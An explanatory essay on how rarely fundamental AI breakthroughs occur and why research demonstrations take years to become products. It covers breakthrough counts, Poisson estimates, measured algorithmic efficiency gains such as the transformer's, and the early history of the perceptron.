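# Why fundamental AI breakthroughs are rare and why research demonstrations take years to become products

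## What separates a breakthrough, a demonstration and a product?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines for tasks people do with their minds, such as recognizing a face, translating a sentence or planning a route. Most AI today relies on machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules for a task from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. The field took shape in the mid-1950s. People who argue about its future regularly point out that few ideas have changed how most researchers work, and that systems that ran well in a laboratory have often needed many years to reach the public.

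A fundamental breakthrough in machine learning is a new method that changes how most of a field works, rather than an improvement within the existing method. Some people argue that such breakthroughs come decades apart. Kai-Fu Lee, a speech-recognition researcher who later ran Google in China and now invests in AI companies, counted only one since 1957, deep learning, in *We Are Here To Create* (2018). He didn't count machines that win at the board game Go or diagnose cancer, which he called "mere applications" in a talk that October, according to Quartz's *There's only been one AI breakthrough*.

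The other claim is that products trail demonstrations by years. A demonstration is a system that works on chosen inputs or a standard test, usually run by its makers under favorable conditions. A product is a system that people outside the research team rely on, at a price and an error rate they accept. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their view of AI on the gap between the laboratory and ordinary life. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe many steps between a gain in capability and its effect on society, with delays at each step.

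### How a neural network learns

Deep learning is a way of training neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula made of many small, similar steps. Each step, called a "neuron" by loose analogy with the brain, takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as turning negative totals into zero. The neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For a photograph, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the last outputs might be one score for "cat" and another for "dog". The weights, which are set by training rather than by hand, determine which score is higher.

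Training sets them. Suppose a single neuron, with no further adjustment, receives the inputs 0.5 and 1.0 and has the weights 0.8 and −0.2. Its output is 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.2. If the right answer was 1, the output is 0.8 too low. A simple training rule adds to each weight half the error times the input that the weight multiplied: 0.2 for the first weight and 0.4 for the second. The weights are now 1.0 and 0.2, the same inputs give 0.7, and the error has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.3. Training a full network means making corrections of this kind to all its weights, over a great many examples. (The hard part is working out how much a weight in an early layer contributed to a mistake at the end.)

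The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that, with enough layers and examples, the early layers of an image network learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Researchers call such patterns features. Programmers used to have to design features themselves, but deep learning networks, which have many layers, learn their own.

Training a network requires data and compute. The dataset is the collection of examples the network learns from. Lee remarked that a person learns to recognize faces from perhaps a few hundred examples, whereas a network would ideally have billions. Compute is the amount of calculation, usually counted in arithmetic operations. A simple network with a billion weights performs about a billion multiplications for each example, so a billion examples require about a billion billion multiplications, and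 correcting the weights takes more. The compute used to train the leading language models, the networks behind chatbots, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A single training run now uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

A sound method can still be useless without enough data to learn from or enough computing power to run it. According to Lee, most of the technology for deep learning already existed in the 1980s, but researchers lacked both.

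Researchers compare trained networks using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A benchmark can settle an argument quickly, as in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet mislabeled 15 percent of the pictures in an image-recognition contest and its nearest rival mislabeled 26 percent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. But benchmark results are much weaker evidence that a system will be useful. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give some reasons: benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, they often calibrate difficulty against earlier AI systems rather than people, and developers sometimes train for the test. Some models have even had the test questions in their training data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also describes evaluations that fall behind the progress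 they were meant to measure.

### Four dates

Disputes about how fast AI moves often come down to where each side starts and stops the clock. For any technology there are four dates to keep apart:

1. **First publication of the idea.** Someone describes the method in enough detail for others to try it.
2. **First convincing demonstration.** A system that uses the idea works well enough to persuade specialists who had no hand in it.
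3. **First product.** People outside the research team begin to rely on such a system.
4. **Wide use.** Most of those who could use the product do so. The spread from the first users to this point is diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's development somewhat differently, into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that runs on it (innovation) and law firms' adoption of the tool (diffusion). This division is sensible for questions about social effects, but it treats the idea and the first working system as one stage, and in AI they can be decades apart.

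An invented example, a program that reads doctors' handwritten prescriptions, shows how much the choice of dates matters. A researcher publishes the method in 1975. In 2000 a university team demonstrates the program on neat samples that the team chose, and it misreads 2 percent of the words. On ordinary prescriptions it misreads 16 percent, which is too many for any pharmacist to accept. Engineers then halve the error rate on ordinary prescriptions every four years, to 8 percent in 2004, 4 percent in 2008 and 2 percent in 2012. At 2 percent, with a person checking, the program saves pharmacies money, and a company begins to sell it. By 2016 most pharmacies use it.

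| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years | How the technology looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication, 1975 | Wide use, 2016 | 41 | Extremely slow |
| Publication, 1975 | Demonstration, 2000 | 25 | A forgotten idea that revived |
| Demonstration, 2000 | First product, 2012 | 12 | Promising but always late |
| First product, 2012 | Wide use, 2016 | 4 | Sudden |

Every row describes the same program. Its error rate on real prescriptions fell steadily between 2000 and 2012, yet a pharmacist would have noticed no change for twelve years and then rapid change. An investor who saw the demonstration in 2000 and expected a product by 2003 would have been disappointed, and might well have stopped watching before the product came. This is one way people come to overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, a tendency that Vardi's *The Long Game of Research*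 cites as Amara's Law, after the forecaster Roy Amara.

A breakthrough has no fixed date, because people decide afterwards that one happened and date it to whichever event they find most telling. Lee dated the ideas behind deep learning to the 1980s, but in a public conversation, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he placed the breakthrough "ten years ago", or around 2008. Quartz, reporting the same argument from him, dated it to the 2012 image contest. These dates span more than twenty years, though all these accounts treat the breakthrough as one event.

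The third date depends on what the system is for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5, which is a trained network, from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. ChatGPT is a product for someone who wants a letter drafted, but the same technology is still mostly a demonstration for someone who wants a whole job done without supervision. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research institute (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its own capabilities index.

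A test with freelance projects supports the same conclusion, though it also shows how quickly AI systems can improve. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real projects, in fields such as architecture and video, on which judges rated an AI system's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system scored 2.5 percent when the test came out, and Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent. A client who needs reliable work cannot hand over the whole job at that rate, but a freelancer who checks and repairs the output may already find the tool worth paying for.

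Of all these dates, the date of wide use varies most with how it is defined. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix reached their own early milestones. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object that two months is long enough for curious people to try a product but too short for anyone to reorganize their work. They add that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day.

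Surveys of doctors' AI use give very different results. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The first figure suggests that AI is already widely used in medicine and the second that its use has barely begun, but both may be accurate because the surveys asked different questions of different doctors.

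### What rests on the two claims

People use the rarity of breakthroughs to argue that advanced AI is far off. Lee argued that the rapid successes after 2012 came from applying one method to many problems. In his view, once those applications run out, further progress has to wait for a new method, and new methods are rare and unpredictable. He concluded that talk of superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people, had no basis in engineering, and he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "pretty confident" human-level intelligence would not come within twenty years.

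Five years later he had changed his mind. In a 2023 profile, TIME's *Kai-fu Lee*, he said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work better than a person, that "by some measures, we've already achieved it". His count of breakthroughs may still be defensible, but their rarity was a poor guide to the five years that followed. In 2018 he held that deep learning could master only one narrow domain at a time, but today's general-purpose systems are also built on deep learning, and most use the transformer, a neural network design that researchers published in 2017. If the transformer was a second breakthrough, it had already happened when Lee said he had seen no other. If it was an improvement within deep learning, then AI became general without a new breakthrough.

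Lee no longer supports this conclusion, but others still do. Andrew Ng, who helped found the Google Brain research team, said in February 2026 that AI matching human intelligence was still "many decades away", according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026). His definition is demanding, requiring one system to be able to learn both to drive a truck and to write a doctoral thesis. The same article mentions a survey in which AI experts gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 10 percent chance by 2027.

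The lag between demonstration and product supports a different conclusion, that society will have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that if benefits and harms arrive only when people use AI, governments and companies can shape them at that stage and worry less about how fast laboratories move. They expect this to hold even if capabilities advance quickly, so their view does not depend on breakthroughs being rare. Rare breakthroughs do not have to mean slow adoption, either. Lee insisted that inventions were rare but expected existing methods to spread so fast that machines would take over half of all jobs within fifteen or twenty years.

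The AI Futures Project disputes the lag argument's choice of users. Narayanan and Kapoor cited fields such as criminal justice and hospital medicine, where they found AI in use to be decades behind AI in research. The forecasters answer that the boldest adopters set the pace rather than the most cautious, and that the boldest are the AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it runs. If so, the model could have large effects before there is any product, without passing through the third and fourth dates, where most of the delay is supposed to occur.

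Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their argument from slow diffusion is limited when harm is deliberate. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their reply to an essay by the writer Derek Thompson, they note that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. They therefore base their case against drastic regulation of misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and use slow diffusion to support their argument about jobs. They also concede, in a note to their newsletter, that their thesis as a whole is more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

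## How many fundamental breakthroughs has AI had, and how far apart were they?

Kai-Fu Lee counted only one breakthrough in the history of AI. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists three in the past 14 years: AlexNet, the transformer and large language models. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025), the AI researcher Jack Morris counts four: deep networks in 2012, the transformer in 2017, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model toward the kinds of answers people rate highly) in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024.

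All three counts cover the same history and differ mainly in how large a change must be to count as a breakthrough. The third breakthrough in Lu and colleagues' list is transformers trained on far more text, so someone who counts methods rather than abilities would stop at two. Morris credits his third to a 2022 OpenAI paper, with the caveat that he knows of no earlier one. But Paul Christiano and colleagues had published the technique in 2017, the same year as the transformer, so the two were not five years apart.

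Morris also doubts that the four breakthroughs he lists were new ideas. He argues that the underlying methods existed in the 1990s or earlier, and that each advance came when researchers found a way to learn from a new source of data. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a very large collection of labeled pictures, and transformers learned from text from the web. Training on human feedback added people's judgments of good writing. Reasoning models learn from programs that can check answers automatically, such as calculators and compilers.

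The table below applies a strict and a loose definition of "breakthrough" to the same events. The strict count includes only new ways of making machines learn that researchers adopted across the field. The loose count adds network designs and training stages that transformed one large branch of AI, such as work on language. Both counts start in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, the method that lets training correct the weights in a network's early layers.

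| Event | Year | Years since the last event, strict count | Years since the last event, loose count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation becomes widely known | 1986 | start | start |
| AlexNet wins the image contest | 2012 | 26 | 26 |
| Transformer | 2017 | not counted | 5 |
| Training on human ratings | 2022 | not counted | 5 |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | not counted | 2 |
| No further event so far | 2026 | 14 | 2 |

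The transformer is the hardest case to classify. Its inventors designed it for translation, but researchers now use it for images, sound and proteins too. If it belongs in the strict count, the gaps in that count become 26 and 5 years.

The apparent speed-up in the last column is largely the result of applying the loose standard only to the years after 2012. There is a good case for including at least two earlier network designs. One is the convolutional network of the late 1980s, which AlexNet used. The other is the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997, which processes text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward.

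The Median Group, a small research organization, applied one low threshold to the whole record. In 2018 it compiled a list of insights reaching back to Han dynasty China, defining an insight as an advance in understanding that lets a machine do more without using more resources. According to a review of forecasting models by Epoch AI, the group took the discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945, which implies a constant rate of discovery. To turn that rate into a date for human-level AI, the user must guess what fraction of the necessary insights people have found. With the settings Epoch summarized, the model gives a 4 percent chance by 2030 and 15 percent by 2100.

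Epoch's staff gave this model only 3 percent of the total weight when they ranked five models by trustworthiness. They particularly doubted the straight line, because the easiest insights may already be gone, or a growing number of researchers may find new ones faster. But the list still helps correct the shorter ones. If mostly modest insights arrive steadily and each has a small chance of mattering enormously, breakthroughs will still come at irregular intervals, sometimes decades apart and sometimes close together.

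Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, reached the opposite conclusion in an older count. He proposed in 2003 that each major breakthrough in computer science comes about twice as fast as the one before, and repeated the claim in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). His list includes the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage's program-controlled computer in the 1830s, and the theory of computation and the first working computers in the 1930s and early 1940s. The gaps are roughly two centuries and one century, and if they kept halving after 1940, the number of breakthroughs would grow without limit by about 2040. But two gaps are very little evidence for a law, especially when whoever draws up the list can count Kurt Gödel's logic, Alan Turing's mathematics and Konrad Zuse's machines as a single event.

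### What the counts imply about the next five years

The standard way to turn a count of past breakthroughs into a forecast is a Poisson process, which models events that happen at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate. *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters* (2011), which applies the model to civilizations elsewhere in the galaxy, gives radioactive decay and telephone calls reaching a switchboard as examples that it fits well. If λ (lambda) is the average number of events per year, the chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − exp(−λt), where exp(−λt) is the chance of no events.

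The strict count is one breakthrough per 26 years, the gap between 1986 and 2012. That is 312 months, so the chance of a breakthrough in any given month is about 1 in 312. The chance of 60 months in a row without one is 311/312 raised to the 60th power, or 0.825. The chance of at least one breakthrough in the next five years is therefore a little over 17 percent, the same answer the formula gives.

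The count by Lu and colleagues gives two events in the 14 years after AlexNet, or one every seven years. With λt = 5/7, the chance of a breakthrough within five years under this looser definition is 1 − exp(−5/7), or about 51 percent. The strict definition implies a longer wait.

Neither figure is very reliable. If loosely defined breakthroughs had always come once every 26 years on average, two or more would still fall within a given 14-year period about 10 percent of the time, so the higher rate since 2012 could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence intervals are also wide. Two events in 14 years are consistent with anywhere from an 8 to a 92 percent chance of at least one breakthrough in five years, and one event in 26 years is consistent with anywhere from under 1 percent to 66 percent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly describes fundamental conceptual breakthroughs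 as rare, and as hard to predict because there is so little data about them.

The choice of starting date also biases the estimate. "Three breakthroughs in 14 years" starts the period with AlexNet and counts it, which guarantees at least one breakthrough. Including AlexNet raises the estimated chance of a breakthrough within five years from 51 to 66 percent. Leaving it out removes only part of the bias, because people choose to start in 2012 because they know a busy period followed. If the period starts in 1986 instead, the count becomes three breakthroughs in 40 years and the chance drops to 31 percent.

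A period that ends at an event is just as suspect. The 17 percent figure comes from a count that stops in 2012, the year of a breakthrough. If nothing since then qualifies as fundamental, the count should also include the following 14 years, which makes one event in 40 years and lowers the five-year chance to 12 percent.

Breakthroughs are probably also not independent. Large language models are built from transformers, and AlexNet's success brought in the money, people and chips that later work depended on. But Lu and colleagues argue that each success also draws researchers toward the same ideas, leaving less variety for the next one to build on. The formula understates the chance of another breakthrough soon after the last if the first effect is stronger, and overstates it if the second is.

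Some researchers look for sudden jumps in performance instead of counting ideas. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on Katja Grace's extensive search for such jumps in the history of other technologies, from which Grace concluded that the base rate of jumps for AI is relatively low. The search covers many more cases than a list of AI breakthroughs does. But the rate of jumps doesn't measure how often important ideas arrive, since they can arrive without one. The paper also allows that a large enough change of paradigm could make the historical rate a poor guide.

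### Measuring how much an advance saves

A count gives equal weight to every event that clears the threshold. The alternative is to measure how much compute each advance saves. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. If the old method needs 600 units of compute to reach a certain score and the new one needs 100, the gain is 6.

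Researchers long assumed that the efficiency gain from a new method was the same for small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain so that it can vary with scale. If the old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C/f(C), then the gain at that scale is f(C). It may be 2 for a small model and 200 for a large one.

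*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, analyzed hundreds of published language models. This work led to an estimate that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so a developer in 2023 could match a given level of performance with one 22,000th of the compute. The estimate measures the part of the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, by taking whatever growth is left after they account for the inputs. This method doesn't identify the inventions responsible, so the gain could have come from hundreds of small improvements or from one or two large ones.

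Gundlach and colleagues first looked for the small improvements. In an ablation experiment, they trained a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million weights, and then replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent to see how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. A newer way of encoding each word's position in the sentence saved 44 percent of the compute, and a newer formula for the adjustment inside each neuron saved 17 percent. Changing the schedule for slowing training toward the end saved less than 5 percent. Two of the larger savings, 87 percent each, came from changing where and how the network rescales its internal numbers and from changing the rule for updating the weights.

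These savings also overlap. When the researchers reversed four of the changes together, they measured a combined gain of only 1.33 times, while multiplying the separate results predicted 3.43 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Such a test makes the modern engine look more important than it was. They also noticed that papers proposing an improvement usually report a larger gain than later papers that test it alongside others, which is a reason for caution about any list of advances based on their inventors' claims.

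All the changes tested, including the step from the LSTM to the transformer, produced a combined gain of about 7.9 times at this small scale. Published estimates for three untested changes (better datasets, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word) raised the total to about 76 times, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

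### Two innovations and a growing computer budget

Their proposed explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text and plotted loss against compute. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted a fixed floor from the loss and studied how fast the rest fell as compute increased. The remaining loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for the modern transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM.

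This small difference compounds as compute grows. When the transformer gets ten times more compute, an LSTM needs 10 to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 24 times more, to match it. Every tenfold increase multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage is roughly 6 times in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations, which is tiny by current standards. By 2023, the largest runs in the historical trend that Gundlach and colleagues used had reached about 1.3 × 10²² operations. Extending the curves to that scale gives a gain of 352 times from switching to the transformer.

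They found one other innovation whose value depends strongly on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger network and more training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that the rule put too much of the budget into network size. When the budget grows tenfold, Kaplan's rule makes the network 5.4 times larger and supplies 1.9 times as much text, while the Chinchilla formula makes it 2.8 times larger and supplies 3.5 times as much. At the 2023 scale, this change reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. The remaining innovations contribute a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360.

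Because the gains multiply, the way to compare their shares is to take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A logarithm to base 2 gives the number of doublings in each factor:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
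| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing together account for 10.3 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88 percent. Their combined gain is about 1,300-fold, and the rest of a decade's tested work on language models multiplies that by only 2.6. The rebalancing is hardly a fundamental breakthrough, since it corrected a two-year-old rule of thumb. That leaves one new design, the transformer, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the doublings.

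This is the best quantitative support for the view that large advances are few. It also exposes a weakness in Morris's suggestion that, if nobody had invented the transformer, researchers might have used the LSTM or another design and learned as much from the same data. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM and the transformer were trained on the same text, and the LSTM fell further behind with every increase in compute. Morris cites a group who spent about a year adapting a rival design, the state-space model, until it roughly matched a transformer on the same data. That may show that the transformer has substitutes, but the LSTM doesn't seem to be one.

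The result also helps explain why people recognize breakthroughs late. A sixfold saving in a small experiment is good but not extraordinary, and a researcher with a modest computer could not have known that it would grow to several hundredfold at larger scale. Some methods might do worse than existing ones on a small scale and better on a large one. Counting breakthroughs by how impressive they looked on publication would miss these methods.

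### How far the figures can be trusted

The experiments were very small, with transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million weights and final runs that took three days on eight graphics chips. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, whose own estimate is under examination, objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from runs of fewer than 10¹⁸ operations to runs about 100,000 times larger. The transformer's advantage might stop growing over that range, or grow faster.

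Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in the curves. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total gain with the gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger than they measured. If the curves must match the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Without that requirement, it ranges from 17 to more than 2 million. The transformer and the rebalancing account for most of the gain in every version, so the finding that progress was concentrated is more reliable than the estimate of 3,360.

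Uneven tuning may also exaggerate the gap between transformers and LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but have published very little about how to scale up LSTMs, which might do better with the same care. Something similar happened with one simple training rule, which specialists long considered hopeless for transformers until others found settings that removed most of its disadvantage.

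The choice of baseline affects the result even more. Suppose developers train a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute but no change of method. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows, but it stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. A smooth rise in measured algorithmic progress can therefore come from a single old invention and growing compute.

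Gundlach and colleagues also cover only 2012 to 2023, and measure only reductions in the compute a model needs to learn to predict text. Their baseline is an LSTM of the sort available in 2012, so their total leaves out the arrival of deep learning. It also excludes human feedback and reasoning, which make up half of Morris's list. They cite an estimate by Ho and Arden Berg that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times more compute in initial training, although these models cost more to run.

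### Rival estimates

The first estimates of this kind were for image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that in 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, studied more than a hundred models and concluded that better methods were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. They also showed that the choice of performance target can change the estimated pace about tenfold. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later methods seem to have added little. But early models might never reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to later methods.

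Several estimates for language models are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into one measure of ability, and its main method gives a saving of about six times a year. It assumes that gains are the same at every scale because there was too little data to check. Ho's guess is now about ten times a year. Unlike most of the other estimates, it includes post-training, the stages such as human feedback and reasoning that follow a model's initial training on text.

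In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's best public recipe from 2019 to 2025, pairing every recipe with each year's best public text collection. Their estimate is at the low end, with better methods and text together saving a factor of 1.57 a year.

| Source | What it covers | Compute saved per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |
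| Gundlach and colleagues | Largest language models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | none per year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, decade to 2022 | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, initial training | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language models, mostly initial training | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | Language models, all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

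The rows differ partly because they cover different models, periods and stages of training. The 2024 estimate also has a statistical problem, because it treats all laboratories at a given date as equally skilled, when the ones with the most compute probably also have the best methods. Parker Whitfill showed that this could bias the result in either direction, and Ho concedes that the true rate might be up to nine times slower than the estimate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the methods that all developers share from those specific to each company. Shared methods improved efficiency by only 7.5 times, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same result.

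However, if a large advance saves more compute on larger computers, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the advance and the extra compute. The extra compute would have achieved much less without the transformer, which would have been a modest improvement on smaller computers.

### Better data, and advances still to be counted

Ho suspects that the faster estimates measure something other than new methods. GPT-2 came out in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3 followed nearly six years later. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but their designs are broadly similar. Ho thinks much of the difference lies in the training data, and Beren argues this at length in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

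Some of that saving comes from how compute is counted. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities for about 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, without which DistilBERT could not have learned with so little.

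Patel and Han tested the data explanation directly. Their 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and their 2025 text came from a far larger scrape of the web that a trained program had filtered for quality. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. For training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, rather than the 44 expected from multiplying the two figures, which is another sign that improvements overlap.

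This fits well with Gundlach and colleagues' account, because Patel and Han's earliest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer. Patel and Han therefore measured progress after the switch to transformers, and they found that better text contributed more than better recipes. Scraping, filtering and cleaning text is steady work that no one would list as a breakthrough. The result may not hold for the largest models, because poor text harms them less. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant, because much of it was meant to keep very large training runs from failing, which does not show up as saved compute.

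More than two innovations may matter at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points to mixture-of-experts, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as a constant gain of 2. Later studies suggest that this gain also grows with compute, though their estimates of how fast differ. One estimate is 7 times for a run of 10²² operations, and another is 20 times for a run a hundred times smaller. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, within a factor of two of the original 22,000. Only three innovations would then explain almost all of the gain.

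The pattern may also reflect where researchers have been looking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that past advances favored large models, but suggests that researchers may have found those advances because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have looked for methods that work well at small scale, as some university groups do now.

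Theorists disagree about whether another advance comparable to the transformer is possible without abandoning the present design. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that general properties of neural networks like today's fix the exponents, the rates at which loss falls as training grows. On this account, ordinary changes to data or design lower the whole curve by a constant factor, as most of the refinements tested by Gundlach and colleagues did, and a steeper curve would require a different class of model. But *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper curve from changes to the transformer itself, chiefly letting the network grow. One of the paper's models matched a version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute, though GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the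 figure probably also reflects several years of better data and training methods. The steeper curve is the more important result because the saving in compute will keep growing if the curve persists in much larger models.

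## Why did neural networks take decades to work?

The longest gap in the strict count is the 26 years between the popularization of backpropagation in 1986 and AlexNet's win in 2012. The gap is 54 years if measured from the perceptron, the learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. Slow computers, a shortage of data, missing training tricks and researchers giving up on a good idea all contributed to the delay, but at different times. Until the 1980s, the main obstacle was that almost nobody knew how to train a network with several layers. Once researchers did know, they lacked the compute and data to train one large enough to be useful outside a few narrow tasks.

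### The perceptron and its limits

*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) proposed a model of how a brain might learn to recognize things. Light sensors sent signals through random connections to a layer of intermediate units, which sent their own signals to an output. Training strengthened or weakened the intermediate units' signals until the output was usually right. After simulating the idea on an IBM 704 computer, Rosenblatt's laboratory built a machine called the Mark 1. It had 400 sensors, 512 intermediate units and 8 outputs, according to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a history based on interviews with many of the people involved.

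Rosenblatt told The New York Times in 1958 that no device before his had been able to think like a human brain, according to IEEE Spectrum. He was more careful in his paper, where he wrote that a perceptron could learn to name the color of an object, but that naming the object to the left of the square would generally be too hard for it and would probably require a machine more advanced in principle. He also admitted that it judged how similar two images were by how much the sensors they activated overlapped. A square on the left of its field of view activated different sensors from a square on the right, so what it learned about one didn't help with the other.

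A more basic limit is that a single neuron can't detect when exactly one of two lamps is on, whatever its weights. The neuron fires whenever its weighted total exceeds some threshold. With both lamps off, the total is zero, so the threshold can't be below zero or the neuron would fire. Each lamp alone has to push the total over the threshold, but then both lamps together push it higher still, and the neuron fires when it shouldn't.

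An extra neuron between the lamps and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both lamps are on, and its weight of −2 to the output cancels the +1 from each lamp. Specialists knew this by 1961, but they had no reliable rule for training the extra neuron, because a training example includes the right answer for the output but not for the neurons in between.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proved similar limits for larger machines in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). To tell whether the number of lit sensors is odd or even, for example, a perceptron needs at least one intermediate unit connected to every sensor, which defeats the purpose of combining many small, local observations. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. Minsky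 and Papert offered only a short "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons to several trainable layers was "sterile", and they called testing this judgement an important research problem.

MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) repeats the usual story that this book made most researchers abandon neural networks. Olazaran found that two of the three American groups he studied had already abandoned them. Bernard Widrow, who led the group at Stanford University, recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried" to train several layers but never succeeded. In the mid-1960s he turned to antennas that tune out interference, where the learning rule he had developed for single-layer networks worked very well. Engineers later used the same rule in modems and telephone echo cancellers. The group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute got stuck on the same training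 problem while its money was running out. It hired a former student of Minsky's and began work on a robot that reasoned with explicit symbols and rules.

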